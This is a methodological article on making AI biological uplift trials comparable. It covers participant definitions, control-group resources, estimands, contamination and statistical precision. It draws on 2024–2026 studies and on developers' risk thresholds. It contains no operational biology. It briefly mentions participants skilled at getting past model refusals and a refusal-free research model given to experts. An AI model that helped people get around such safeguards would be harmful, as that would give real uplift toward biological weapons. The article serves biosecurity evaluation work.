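# Making AI biological uplift trials comparable: participants, control groups and measures of success

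## What an uplift trial measures and why trials disagree

An uplift trial measures how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it, a difference called uplift. In biology, AI companies and research groups run these trials mainly to learn whether large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could help an unskilled person do work that used to require years of training. Much of this work has medical uses, but some of it could also contribute to a biological weapon, so companies and governments use trial results when deciding how to release and safeguard new models.

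Two trials from February 2026 appear to contradict each other. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported that novices (people with little or no laboratory experience) were 4.16 times more accurate on biology problems when they could use LLMs. The participants worked entirely on computers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a physical laboratory and found no significant difference in how many completed the core workflow (5.2% with LLMs and 6.6% without).

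Both teams supplied leading mid-2025 models and gave the comparison participants ordinary internet access, but their results need not conflict, because they measure different things. The 4.16 figure is based on how often people answered correctly. The 5.2% and 6.6% are the shares of people who finished a long chain of physical work. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the laboratory trial, points out that failing any one of the three core tasks meant failing the whole. A novice with an LLM could therefore answer many more questions correctly and still not finish the physical work.

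*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares the two results and suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. That may well be true, but the results cannot show that the kind of task explains the gap, because the trials also differ in who took part, what counted as success and how the researchers quantified it.

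### How an uplift trial works

Researchers would ideally study would-be attackers, but they cannot advertise for them, so they recruit stand-ins such as students. Hong and colleagues advertised around Boston at universities, on social media and at community events, and enrolled 153 people.

Researchers then assign the AI at random. If participants could choose for themselves, the most motivated or capable might choose the AI more often, and the researchers could not separate its effect from the effects of motivation and ability. Random assignment tends to even out such differences, including those nobody thought to measure. In the laboratory trial, an independent statistician allocated 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the control group, using a public source of random numbers and timestamps that the team had registered beforehand. The team also registered its main outcome before participants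 started work, which made it hard to switch to a more striking one later.

Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned 47 participants with science or engineering backgrounds to work with or without LLMs. Another 10, from fields such as English and philosophy, alternated between the two conditions from one task to the next. Alternation lets researchers compare each person's results with and without an LLM, which is valuable with so few people. But what a participant learns from an LLM on one task may help on a later task without one, which would make the uplift look smaller than it is.

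The AI group normally gets everything the control group gets, plus the AI. In both February trials, the AI group had the internet and LLMs, while the control group had only the internet. The comparison therefore shows how much LLMs add to resources people already have, which is a narrower question than how much an LLM helps a novice compared with having no resources.

Researchers can't safely ask novices to do anything truly dangerous, so they use surrogate tasks, which are harmless but call for similar skills. Participants in the laboratory trial had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks with low-risk materials. Staff gave them goals but no instructions on how to reach them. Three of the five tasks together modelled the core of a virology workflow. The computer-based trial consisted of eight sets of questions and problems, and participants had up to 13 hours for the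 longest.

Graders should not know which group produced the work they score, since a grader who expects the AI to help may judge its users' borderline work more leniently. Hong and colleagues had participants submit samples under code names. Two couriers who took no part in the scoring collected the samples, and the team interspersed the two groups' samples before testing them.

Participants are harder to blind. A drug trial can give its control group a sugar pill, but Zhang and colleagues note that there is no placebo for an LLM. People who know they have one may work with more confidence, and people who know they lack one may give up sooner. Researchers have to judge, based on what they want to know, whether to treat this as a bias to remove or as part of how people really use AI.

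Finally, the researchers compare the two groups and work out how uncertain the comparison is. This matters for the puzzle above because a trial can find no significant difference even when LLMs do have an effect. So few people finished the laboratory workflow that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with LLMs cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

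### Stating exactly what a trial estimates

Medical statisticians distinguish between what a trial is trying to measure, the estimand, and the number it produces, the estimate. *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024), a guide for medical researchers, defines an estimand as a description of the exact treatment effect that a study aims to quantify. The figure of 4.16 is an estimate, so anyone comparing it with another estimate first needs to know what effect it estimates.

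An estimand has five parts. One is the population, the people for whom the researchers want to know the effect. For example, the population might be adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques, the limit used in the laboratory trial. Zhang and colleagues also studied novices, but identified them from participants' own accounts of their backgrounds, so a person could count as a novice in one trial but not the other.

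The conditions compared are the resources each group may use, such as the internet plus any LLM from three named companies for one group and the internet alone for the other. Some uplift studies in other fields give their control groups access to human experts. An AI might add a lot for people who have a search engine but very little for people who can ask an expert, so changing what the control group may use can shrink the uplift even if the AI stays the same.

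The endpoint is the outcome recorded for each participant, for example whether a person completes all three core tasks within eight weeks. The February trials differ most in their endpoints. The laboratory trial recorded one result per person, which was whether they completed the workflow. The computer-based trial measured the accuracy of answers, and each of the 10 participants who alternated between conditions worked through many questions.

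Researchers also have to choose how to handle disruptions, which Kahan and colleagues call intercurrent events. These occur after the trial starts and affect either the treatment someone receives or the meaning of their result. Suppose a member of the AI group stops using the LLM in the second week. The researchers can use that person's result anyway, which gives the effect of offering people an LLM. Or they can estimate how the person would have done if they had kept using it, which gives the effect of steady use but relies on assumptions that the trial's data cannot confirm.

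How a trial handles dropout can change its results. Kahan and colleagues define stopping the assigned treatment as an intercurrent event, whereas withdrawing from the study results in missing data. In the laboratory trial, the two occurred together because participants could use their assigned tools only during sessions. Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions. The main analysis counted them as not completing the work, and a second analysis excluded them. On one of the five tasks, the AI group's advantage was statistically significant only in the second analysis.

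The last part is the summary measure, which turns the two groups' results into one figure. If 10% of the control group and 20% of the AI group succeed, the success rate has doubled, which is a risk ratio of 2. It has also risen by 10 percentage points. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of success instead of the rates, is 2.25. All three correctly describe the same data. The confidence interval that Zhang and colleagues give for their 4.16 is for an odds ratio. The adjusted accuracy behind that figure rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to over 17%.

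The two February trials differ on all five parts, some more than others. Two results should count as comparable if they estimate the same quantity, or if the teams recorded how the quantities differ and a reader can allow for the differences.

Some differences are easy to allow for. If one team reports a risk ratio and another an odds ratio, readers can convert one into the other as long as both teams state how many people succeeded in each group. A change of AI model can also be harmless, or even intended. In reflections published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, a co-author of the laboratory trial proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year. If a later team kept the participants, tasks and scoring the same and used newer models, the change in uplift would be what people wanted to find out, although users' growing familiarity with AI would account for some of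 it.

Readers can't correct for other differences between trials because nobody reported them. In an interview study, one researcher complained that the documents AI companies publish about their models often leave it unclear whether participants had a time limit of a day or a week.

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a control from a baseline. A control is the comparison group inside one trial, while a baseline is a reference point for comparing uplift across trials or over time. A trial can have a good control group and still offer no baseline. For example, two trials run a few years apart might both compare an LLM with "the internet", but the later control group would see AI-written answers at the top of its search results.

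### The trials so far

Few public trials exist in biology, and most of the early ones involved no laboratory work. Hong and colleagues describe the earlier literature as largely text-based planning and information retrieval. They cite, among others, trials by Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI and by Mouton, Lucas and Guest at the research institute RAND, both published in January 2024. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has since run planning trials with novices as part of its testing before releasing new models. Hands-on trials came later and started small, as in the 2025 pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues.

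| Date | Team | Participants | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | 100: 50 experts with doctorates, 50 students with some biology | Computer-based: written answers to planning questions |
| January 2024 | RAND | 36, in small teams, with mixed experience | Computer-based: written operational plans |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Novices, about 8 to 10 | Computer-based: written acquisition plans |
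| December 2025 | Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | Wet-lab: short pilot |
| February 2026 | Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices: 10 from non-science fields, 47 with science or engineering backgrounds | Computer-based: eight sets of questions, design and coding problems |
| February 2026 | Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates | Wet-lab: five tasks over eight weeks |

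The table omits a more recent analysis because it had no new participants. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the transcripts of the laboratory trial in November 2026 and found that the LLMs had frequently given incorrect advice. This complicates the idea that LLMs help with digital work but not with physical work. If bad advice was part of the problem, a better model might produce more uplift on the same laboratory tasks without any improvement in participants' manual skill.

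Large trials are rare partly because they take so long. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year, according to METR. Four new frontier models came out while participants were at work. A company typically has between a few days and a few weeks from the end of training to the planning of a release. That is enough time for a small trial but not an eight-week one. The evidence on any given model is therefore likely to come from several small trials by different teams, which can be combined only if their results are comparable.

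### Why many results stay confidential

Trials are even harder to compare when their results aren't published. In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues, a team led from RAND, interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running an uplift study. The team had approached 53 people, starting from published studies and asking each interviewee to suggest others. The interviews covered 16 studies, with sample sizes from under 20 to nearly 5,000 people. Six studies were on biology, and the rest were on cybersecurity, medicine, software engineering and other fields.

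Nine of the 16 studies had been published and four were under review. The researchers did not expect to publish the other three, for proprietary or security reasons. That count covers all the fields together, so it is weak evidence about biology in particular. It probably also understates how much work stays private, because only one interviewee came from an AI company, despite repeated invitations. Paskov and colleagues attribute this to limits on what company staff may disclose.

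The security reason is the more obvious one in biology. A full account of a trial could include the plans that participants wrote, or show which steps an LLM made easier, and either might help a reader who intends harm. Even reporting the result alone carries some risk. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reporting large uplift could draw attention to what LLMs make possible. They left out operational detail but still published, arguing that hiding the evidence would hold back the development of safeguards. In the laboratory trial, an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security weighed the risks before authorising publication.

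Researchers also have a scientific reason to keep test questions private. A few participants in the computer-based trial found questions from two public question sets posted in full online, so the team stopped collecting data on one of those sets early. Once questions circulate, a high score may show only that someone found the answer, or that it was in a model's training data. But when questions are kept private, outsiders cannot judge how hard they were.

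Companies also have commercial reasons to limit what they disclose. A company may be testing an unannounced model with its safeguards switched off, and it has little incentive to tell competitors what the model can do. Outside researchers who depend on the company for access may have to accept its terms. One interviewee said that a contract can guarantee the right to publish, but Paskov and colleagues caution that this depends on who has the power in the negotiation. A small evaluator that needs early access to an unreleased model is rarely in a strong position to insist on that right.

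## Who counts as a novice or an expert

A company that keeps its trial confidential can still describe its participants to other teams. But calling them "ten novices" would not help much, because teams distinguish novices from experts in different ways. Some go by time spent in a laboratory, some by degrees, and some by what participants say about themselves.

### The entry rules

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues set the most specific rule, a two-week limit on hands-on experience in mammalian cell culture, molecular cloning (joining pieces of DNA) and qPCR (a method for measuring genetic material). The rule did not restrict what participants had studied. Half of them came from biological fields and 81% were undergraduates, so many had probably attended lectures on the science behind the tasks. The limit is also ambiguous, because two weeks of full-time work is about 80 hours, but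 a student who spent one afternoon a week in the lab for a fortnight might also answer "two weeks".

Zhang and colleagues relied on participants' own accounts and gave no comparable limit. The 47 people with backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) could also program in Python, which they needed for the coding tasks. The team called the other 10 non-STEM, although two had studied computing and one was taking a master's degree in psychology, concentrating in neuroscience. The two cohorts worked on different tasks, so the trial cannot show whether a scientific background changes how much an LLM helps.

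*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The 10 participants were employees with no wet-lab experience. This criterion is stricter than a limit of two weeks' experience, but it doesn't limit other education or experience, so an employee with a doctorate in physics could have qualified.

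OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports results for 50 experts and 50 students. The experts had doctorates and professional wet-lab experience. The students needed at least one university-level biology course, with no upper limit. They were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected, with a median age of 25, so OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing them with the experts. A rule meant to select people with little experience needs an upper limit on experience.

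Walsh (2024) notes in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND's participants worked in small groups, whereas OpenAI's worked alone. One biologist in a group can supply knowledge that the others lack, so readers would need to know who worked with whom in RAND's trial, as well as the backgrounds of the 36 participants.

Anthropic has tested both novices and experts. It contracted the participants in its 2025 planning trial through the firms Sepal AI and Mercor, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), but recruitment firms can supply people with very different backgrounds. Anthropic's later trials recruited PhD-level biologists without weapons expertise, according to *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of its testing of Claude Mythos Preview. That description is also broad, since it covers both ecologists and virologists, who would bring very different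 knowledge to a virology task.

### One label, several traits

These rules mix at least five traits: schooling, lab experience, subject knowledge, skill with AI and general reasoning. A person may be strong in one and weak in another. A final-year biology student may know a lot about viruses but have almost no lab experience, while a technician may have practised one technique for thousands of hours but know little theory.

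Hong and colleagues measured more of these traits than most teams and found that experience was uneven within their group of novices. They asked participants about five kinds of laboratory work and scored their experience with each from 0 to 6, for a maximum of 30 points. The average was 4.4 in the control group and 5.0 in the AI group. Most participants were novices at bench work, with 84% scoring 10 or less. About half of the average score came from pipetting (measuring out small volumes of liquid), while cell culture and cloning each averaged only about 0.6 out of 6.

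At the end of the study, 127 participants took a test of non-verbal reasoning on which the general population averages 100. Both groups averaged about 115, higher than roughly 84% of people score. A trial that used the same two-week rule but recruited from the general population would probably have had weaker problem-solvers.

The assignment also put 15 people with a bachelor's or master's degree in the AI group and 7 in the control group. The researchers tested whether the groups were balanced by education and found no significant difference, and chance can easily produce a gap of this size. But readers told only that both groups were novices would not know about the gap.

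### Whether these traits change the effect of AI

If AI helped all kinds of people equally, differences in recruitment would matter much less. Hong and colleagues tested whether prior biology experience, prior LLM experience or non-verbal reasoning changed the effect of AI access, and found none that did.

A trait can affect success without affecting uplift. People who scored one standard deviation higher on the reasoning test had 1.91 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture. But reasoning appeared to help the AI and control groups by similar amounts, so there was no sign that better reasoners gained more from the AI. Prior biology experience predicted neither success nor a larger benefit from the AI.

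This is only weak evidence. The team ran the tests on the cell culture task alone, because too few people completed the harder tasks, and even there the uncertainty was large. For each extra standard deviation of biology experience, the data are compatible with anything from the odds ratio for AI access shrinking by about two thirds to it growing by about a third.

Testing whether AI's effect differs between subgroups takes far more participants than measuring its overall effect. Suppose a team splits its trial into two equal halves, such as more and less experienced participants, and estimates the effect of AI in each. Each estimate rests on half the people, so it has twice the variance (a measure of random error) of the estimate for the whole trial. Subtracting one estimate from the other adds their variances, so the difference has four times the variance. To measure the difference as precisely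 as the overall effect, the team would need four times as many participants, which for this trial means about 600 instead of 153.

The entry rule also meant that nearly all participants had very little experience, so the trial cannot show what a lot of experience would do. The result is a reason not to assume large differences among people who met this rule, but it does not justify combining novices from one trial with experts from another.

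### Skill with AI

Skill with AI, such as knowing how to question a chatbot, should be considered separately because it directly affects only the group that can use AI.

This skill seems to limit what people get out of current models. Zhang and colleagues found that LLMs working alone often scored higher than novices who had access to them. Some of these novices had experience in testing language models or writing prompts, which makes them less typical of novices. They may have been better than most at getting past refusals, for example.

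How much someone uses an LLM is a poor measure of skill, because a person may send many messages whether the conversation is going well or badly. In the laboratory trial, participants' use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the pieces of text that LLMs process), and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis, but heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture.

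One way teams can deal with differences in AI skill is to admit only applicants with a certain level of skill. This makes the AI group more uniform but narrows the population to which the result applies. A trial of skilled users might indicate what most people will be able to do in a few years, but it would probably overstate what most people can do now.

Researchers can also train all participants. Hong and colleagues gave everyone a four-hour introduction to LLMs before assigning them to groups, covering prompting, image tools and how to handle false answers. Because both groups had the training, it cannot by itself explain a difference between them. OpenAI likewise trained participants to use the model effectively and let them ask expert facilitators questions. Training gives participants a minimum level of skill, although the wide range of use in the laboratory trial suggests that four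 hours did not make them equally proficient.

A third option is stratified assignment, in which researchers sort participants by skill and then assign them at random within each level. This matters most in small trials. If a team randomly divides 10 participants, 4 of them skilled with AI, into two groups of 5, the skilled people are evenly split in fewer than half of the possible divisions. Stratification would guarantee an even split. Hong and colleagues did stratify, but by whether people preferred morning or afternoon sessions, and only to manage laboratory space.

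Researchers can adjust for skill when they analyse the results if they measured it before participants received their assigned tools. The laboratory trial collected its baseline surveys at the fifth session, after the AI group had started using LLMs for the study. Early success or frustration could have affected people's answers about AI. The surveys also asked about experience and attitudes, which are not the same as ability. A short exercise before assignment would be more informative. For instance, researchers could give everyone the same flawed LLM answer and see who finds the error.

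### Volunteers as stand-ins for attackers

Even a detailed record of skills leaves out motivation. Hong and colleagues' participants had to be available for eight weeks of half-day sessions and agree to follow safety rules. The team paid them by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study protocol, and barred them from studying the tasks at home. An attacker might have less time or much more, and would also study outside the lab.

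Romero-Severson and colleagues think it is probably impossible to recruit a truly representative group. They consider using pay to imitate an attacker's motivation, but warn that it may attract people who mainly want the money, and that ethical rules limit how much a team can offer. They prefer a varied group whose members they can describe individually, though they acknowledge that varied groups have to be much larger.

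They also suggest choosing the number of participants according to how persistent the imagined attacker is. For an attacker with only a 1% chance of giving up after a recent failure, they suggest starting with at least 100 people in the AI group, to catch uplift that leads to success about 1% of the time. This is a loose rule of thumb, because if each of 100 people has a 1% chance of success, the chance that nobody succeeds is still 37%. Also, 100 people who each try once are a poor substitute for one person who tries 100 times and learns from each failure.

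Volunteers are still useful, because random assignment gives a fair estimate of what AI access does for the people in the trial. Applying that estimate to other people is harder, because it requires a clear idea of who those people are.

### The people named in risk thresholds

Developers' risk thresholds may help define novices and experts, because they often describe the person or group a model might help. These thresholds are levels of capability at which a company says it needs stronger safeguards.

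Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns known weapons and people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, describes the CB-2 actor as a well-resourced team that might use a model to replace extremely specialised expertise.

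The laboratory trial's participants are a fairly close but imperfect match for the people CB-1 describes. Only 22 of the 153 reported a bachelor's or master's degree. The trial also excluded anyone with more than two weeks of practice in the relevant techniques, which a biology degree may well include, so some of the people CB-1 describes were too experienced to take part. If more experienced people can make better use of an LLM, a finding of little uplift among Hong and colleagues' participants offers only limited reassurance about CB-1.

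OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 uses yet another definition of "novice", which is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A film graduate is a novice in Zhang and colleagues' trial but would not obviously be one under this definition. The framework's "High" level covers models that help novices create known threats, and its "Critical" level covers models that help experts develop new ones. OpenAI's 2024 trial included experts, but it tested access to information about known threats, so its tasks did not match the Critical level.

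The CB-2 threshold concerns whether a model can replace rare expertise, so it makes sense that Anthropic's trials test PhD-level biologists who lack that expertise but have enough training to use good advice. But recruiting people with doctorates does not reproduce a well-resourced team, which can divide the work, hire specialists and pay for several attempts.

Thresholds also change. The contents list of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5 includes a virology uplift trial for an earlier level called ASL-4. Participants chosen for one level may not suit the next. Each team should state which actor its participants represent and how they differ from that actor.

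### Whether novices or experts matter more

Researchers disagree about which group deserves the most attention. The main argument for studying novices is that they far outnumber people with specialist training. Zhang and colleagues argue that the need for specialised expertise has been one of the most important barriers to biological weapons. If LLMs weaken that barrier, more people could attempt misuse.

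The case for studying experts is that they start much closer to a dangerous level of ability, so a small improvement could be enough to reach it. They may also use AI better. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can ask more targeted questions and recognise wrong answers, whereas novices may not know what to ask next. On this view, experts would be the first to reach a dangerous level with AI, and researchers who tested only novices would notice the problem late.

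The available data do not settle whether AI helps experts more than novices. In OpenAI's trial, access to GPT-4 raised experts' accuracy scores by more than students' scores, but neither increase was statistically significant. The experts also had a research version that answered risky questions without refusing, so their larger gain may have come from their expertise or from the different model. Hong and colleagues and the Los Alamos team recruited only novices, so neither trial shows how much AI helps experts with physical work.

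Zhang and colleagues report that novices with LLMs outperformed experts with only the internet on three of the four question sets that had expert results. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices could take an hour and a half or more, so part of the novices' advantage may have come from the extra time.

The group in which uplift is easiest to measure need not be the one that contributes most to the risk. Suppose there are a million novices and a thousand experts, and an AI raises each novice's chance of completing some dangerous task from zero to 0.01%, and each expert's from 10% to 20%. The AI then adds 100 people in each group who could complete the task. A trial of 100 novices would almost certainly produce no successes, while a trial of 100 experts might well be enough to detect the increase.

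The real numbers are unknown, and so is the share of each group that would want to cause harm. What an attacker could do also matters, because a novice who copies a known weapon poses a different danger from an expert who designs a new one. Choosing participants to suit a particular threat therefore makes more sense than looking for the one group that matters most. Testing for CB-1 requires participants with basic training, while testing for CB-2 requires participants with much more, and results from one group cannot replace results from the other.

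### Testing each expert with and without AI

Trials with experts are difficult in practice because experts are scarce and differ widely in specialty, practical experience and familiarity with AI. If a trial has only 20 experts, two or three strong virologists in the same group could make AI appear to have an effect, or hide a real one.

One remedy is to have each expert work both with and without AI, as Zhang and colleagues' 10 non-STEM novices did. This can make the estimate of AI's effect much more precise. Suppose that experts' scores on a 100-point task have a standard deviation of 20 points, and that their scores on two such tasks have a correlation of 0.7. A trial with 10 experts in each group would estimate the effect with a standard error, or typical random error, of about 9 points. If the same 20 experts each completed one task with AI and one without, the standard error would fall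 to about 3.5 points. A trial with separate groups would need more than 130 experts in total to match that.

These figures assume that nothing an expert learns from the AI carries over to a later task without it. Suppose the AI adds 10 points to an expert's score, and experts who have it first keep 6 of those points on their second task. Their scores with and without the AI will differ by only 4 points, while the scores of experts who have it second will differ by the full 10. If half the experts work in each order, the average difference will be 7 points, which understates the AI's effect by nearly a third.

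A break between tasks is unlikely to solve this. Doctors testing a drug on the same patients twice can wait until it has left the body, but people don't reliably forget what they have learned. People may retain physical skills even longer than facts. Zhang and colleagues' participants switched back and forth between working with and without an LLM over two months, so almost every task they did without it came after a task they had done with it.

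Teams can limit carry-over by using tasks that call for different knowledge, though the tasks must be about equally difficult. They should randomize both the order and the pairing of task with condition, and report the first-task results separately. Those results are free of carry-over, but they amount to an ordinary two-group trial and lose the extra precision gained by testing each participant under both conditions.

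A safer compromise is to have every expert complete one task without AI before random assignment. All of them then complete a second task, half with AI, and the team adjusts the results for the first score. Because no one has used the AI before the first task, its effects cannot carry over into the comparison. Under the same assumptions as above, the standard error for 20 experts would be a little over 6 points, which is less precise than testing everyone under both conditions but clearly better than ignoring the differences between experts. This design is probably the better choice for a trial of physical work, where practice changes people permanently.

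### What every trial would need to record

Romero-Severson and colleagues ask researchers to record each participant's characteristics individually, as far as ethics rules allow. Another team can then pick out the participants who would have met its own entry criteria, which it couldn't do from a label or an average. In a very small trial, however, a full record could reveal who took part, so teams may have to share broad ranges instead of exact answers.

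Research teams would also need to agree on how to categorise participants' fields. Hong and colleagues report that 82% of participants were in STEM fields in their main text but 88% in an appendix table, perhaps because the two classify some subjects differently. Two teams working separately can expect larger discrepancies than one team's.

A short common record, completed before assignment, would cover most of the differences between the trials so far:

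- the highest qualification the person has finished, any course they are taking now, and their field of study from a shared list;
- hours of hands-on work in each technique that the tasks require, and how recent that work was;
- the score on a short test of relevant biology, taken without AI or the internet;
- how often the person uses AI, and the score on a short practical exercise with it;
- the score on a standard test of general reasoning;
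- how the team recruited and paid the person, and whether they worked alone or with others whose records are also available.

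## What the control group and the AI group may use

Two teams could recruit identical participants, give them the same AI system and still report very different uplift if their control groups had different resources. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a control group always has some technology available. Before AI assistants, for example, programmers already had software that completed their lines of code, so a trial of an assistant measures what it adds to that software.

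### Choosing a comparison

Suppose 35% of people with the internet and a new AI model can complete a laboratory task. The table uses invented success rates to show how much uplift a trial would find with each of five control groups.

| Control group may use | Control group's success rate | Uplift | Question the trial answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task materials | 5% | 30 points | How much do the internet and the new model together help someone who has neither? |
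| Internet without AI | 20% | 15 points | How much does AI add to ordinary online research? |
| Internet and the company's previous model | 28% | 7 points | How much better is the new model than the one it replaces? |
| Internet and a model anyone can download | 31% | 4 points | How much would the new model add to what people can already get? |
| Internet and a human adviser | 40% | -5 points | Can AI replace an experienced teacher? |

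The first comparison gives the largest estimate of uplift but is the least useful, because almost anyone attempting the task would at least have the internet. The second, which both February trials used, is suited to measuring what AI adds as a technology.

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what the release would change. In this example, withholding the new model would leave people with a 31% chance of success, because they could still download the other one. A downloadable model is therefore the most relevant comparison. The company's own previous model is less suitable because the company could withdraw that too.

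A human adviser is the hardest comparison to standardise, since advisers differ in skill and in how much they reveal. Even occasional human help complicates a trial. In the pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues, five people had ChatGPT o1 and the internet and five had only the internet, but staff experts helped anyone in either group who got stuck. Three people in the AI group and one in the control group finished on the first attempt. The team thought the task was too easy to separate the groups well, but could not tell how much of the control group's progress came from the experts. With five people per group, one person's result also changes the success rate by 20 percentage points. The paper reports that three of the five controls succeeded within two attempts, but it describes only two successes.

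### How much "internet only" can vary

Hong and colleagues blocked all known AI tools for their control group, including the AI summaries in search results, on both the study's laptops and the network. Participants could use search engines, research databases, textbooks, videos and reverse image search, which helps identify unfamiliar equipment. They could read forums and social media but not post, and the team blocked email, chatrooms and messaging so that nobody could ask another person for help.

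Zhang and colleagues relied more on participants' cooperation. They told the control group to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries, but anyone who forgot to switch tabs would see one. Neither approach removes online articles written with a chatbot, so a control group may still get some help from AI.

The same ban on posting in forums could take much more help away from the control group in a long trial than in a short one. Specialists answer questions on some forums, but slowly. A participant with eight weeks could post a question, wait for replies and try again, while a participant with 90 minutes probably couldn't.

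Video may matter even more, since both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. If another team blocked video for both groups to make monitoring easier, the AI group might be hurt less because it could ask an LLM to describe a technique. The measured uplift could then rise without any improvement in the AI.

Even a single document can affect the result. In one long virology design problem, Zhang and colleagues gave everyone a published paper that contained much of the necessary background. Of the eight sets of tasks, this was the only one on which novices with LLMs did not outperform the control group. They scored 0.53 on average, compared with 0.58 for the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suspect that the paper removed the need to search the literature, which is where an LLM might have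 helped most. This is plausible, but no group attempted the problem without the paper, and only about 15 people worked on it.

The internet may also contain the answers, as it did for some of the questions in this trial. The team asked participants not to look at them, but participants who ignore such a request could distort a trial's results considerably. For example, a control group might answer 5% of the questions correctly and an AI group 17% when nobody can look up the answers. If both groups find the answers to a fifth of the questions online, their scores rise to 24% and about 34%. The ratio of the AI group's score to the control group's then falls from 3.4 to 1.4, although the AI is just as useful on the remaining questions.

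### When the control group uses AI anyway

Contamination occurs when members of the control group use AI despite the rules. Anyone with a phone can use a chatbot, and one researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected contamination to be a bigger problem in these trials than in drug trials, where the control group usually can't get the drug.

Its effect on a trial is easy to calculate in the simplest case. Let *p*₁ be the success rate in the AI group and *p*₀ the rate that the control group would have without any AI. If a share *c* of the control group gets the full benefit of AI, that share succeeds at the rate *p*₁ and the rest at the rate *p*₀. The control group's observed success rate is then:

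(1 − *c*) × *p*₀ + *c* × *p*₁

Subtracting this from *p*₁ gives the difference that the trial observes:

(1 − *c*) × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

Suppose AI raises the success rate from 20% to 40%, and a quarter of the control group secretly uses it. The control group's rate rises to 25%, so the measured difference is 15 points instead of 20.

Contamination can shrink the risk ratio proportionally more than the risk difference. If AI raises success from 3% to 30%, the true risk ratio is 10. With 10% contamination, the control group's success rate rises to 5.7%, so the risk ratio falls to about 5, while the difference falls from 27 points to about 24. At that level of contamination, the risk ratio can never exceed 10, however helpful the AI is. Teams that report large ratios therefore need especially good evidence that their control groups did not use AI.

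Contamination also makes effects harder to detect because it shrinks the difference between the groups. The number of participants a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of that difference. If 30% of the control group gets the full benefit of AI, the difference shrinks by 30% and the trial needs about twice as many participants.

At the end of the study, Hong and colleagues surveyed their control group about AI use. Of the 76 people, 65 said they had never used an AI tool during the study, 2 said they had used one once, and 2 said they had used one occasionally, in no more than a quarter of sessions. The other 7 did not answer.

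If all four users got the full benefit, *c* is 5.3% and the measured difference is about 95% of the true difference. On the cell culture task, the AI group's success rate was 13.6 points higher than the control group's, so the corrected difference would be a little over 14 points. If the seven people who gave no answer had also all used AI, it would be about 16 points.

Even the first correction is probably too large, because using AI once doesn't give someone the full benefit of having it for eight weeks. If the benefit were proportional to the number of sessions in which people used AI, *c* would be below 1%. The team repeated its analysis without the four users and reached the same conclusions.

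Contamination also does not explain why slightly fewer people completed the core workflow in the AI group than in the control group, because under the formula it can shrink a difference but not reverse it.

These calculations assume that participants answered the survey honestly, which is uncertain because anyone who reported using AI was admitting to breaking the rules. They also assume that those who broke the rules would gain about as much from AI as everyone else. If struggling participants are the most likely to use a chatbot and also gain the most from it, the observed difference will shrink by more than *c*.

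The formula also leaves out spillovers, in which AI advice reaches the control group through other people. For example, a member of the AI group might explain a technique they learned from a chatbot to a friend in the control group. Hong and colleagues reduced this risk by having the two groups work in separate spaces, but they could not supervise conversations outside the laboratory.

Zhang and colleagues have less information about contamination. Their platform recorded every use of the models it hosted, but it could not detect control participants using a chatbot elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. Such use would probably have made the measured uplift smaller, so it is unlikely to explain the large effect they found.

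Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested remedies including locked-down laptops, separate schedules for the two groups and an "amnesty" after the study, in which participants can admit to using AI without penalty. An amnesty seems particularly worthwhile because it takes little effort and lets researchers estimate *c*.

Some also suggested removing rule-breakers from the results, which is riskier. If the weakest members of the control group are the ones who use AI, removing them makes the control group look stronger and the uplift look smaller. A team can report results without rule-breakers as a check, but its main analysis should keep everyone in their assigned group.

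### A baseline that moves

An AI-free control group takes effort to create, so it may no longer resemble ordinary life. Hong and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025 in which 34% of US adults had used ChatGPT, about double the share in 2023. By 2026, someone researching a laboratory technique online has to go out of their way to avoid AI, which an attacker would have no reason to do.

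An AI-free control group therefore doesn't represent well what people would otherwise do, but it can still be a useful baseline. If every trial uses the same baseline, readers can see how much AI adds in total and how that changes over the years. A control group with up-to-date AI instead shows how much a new model adds to what people already have.

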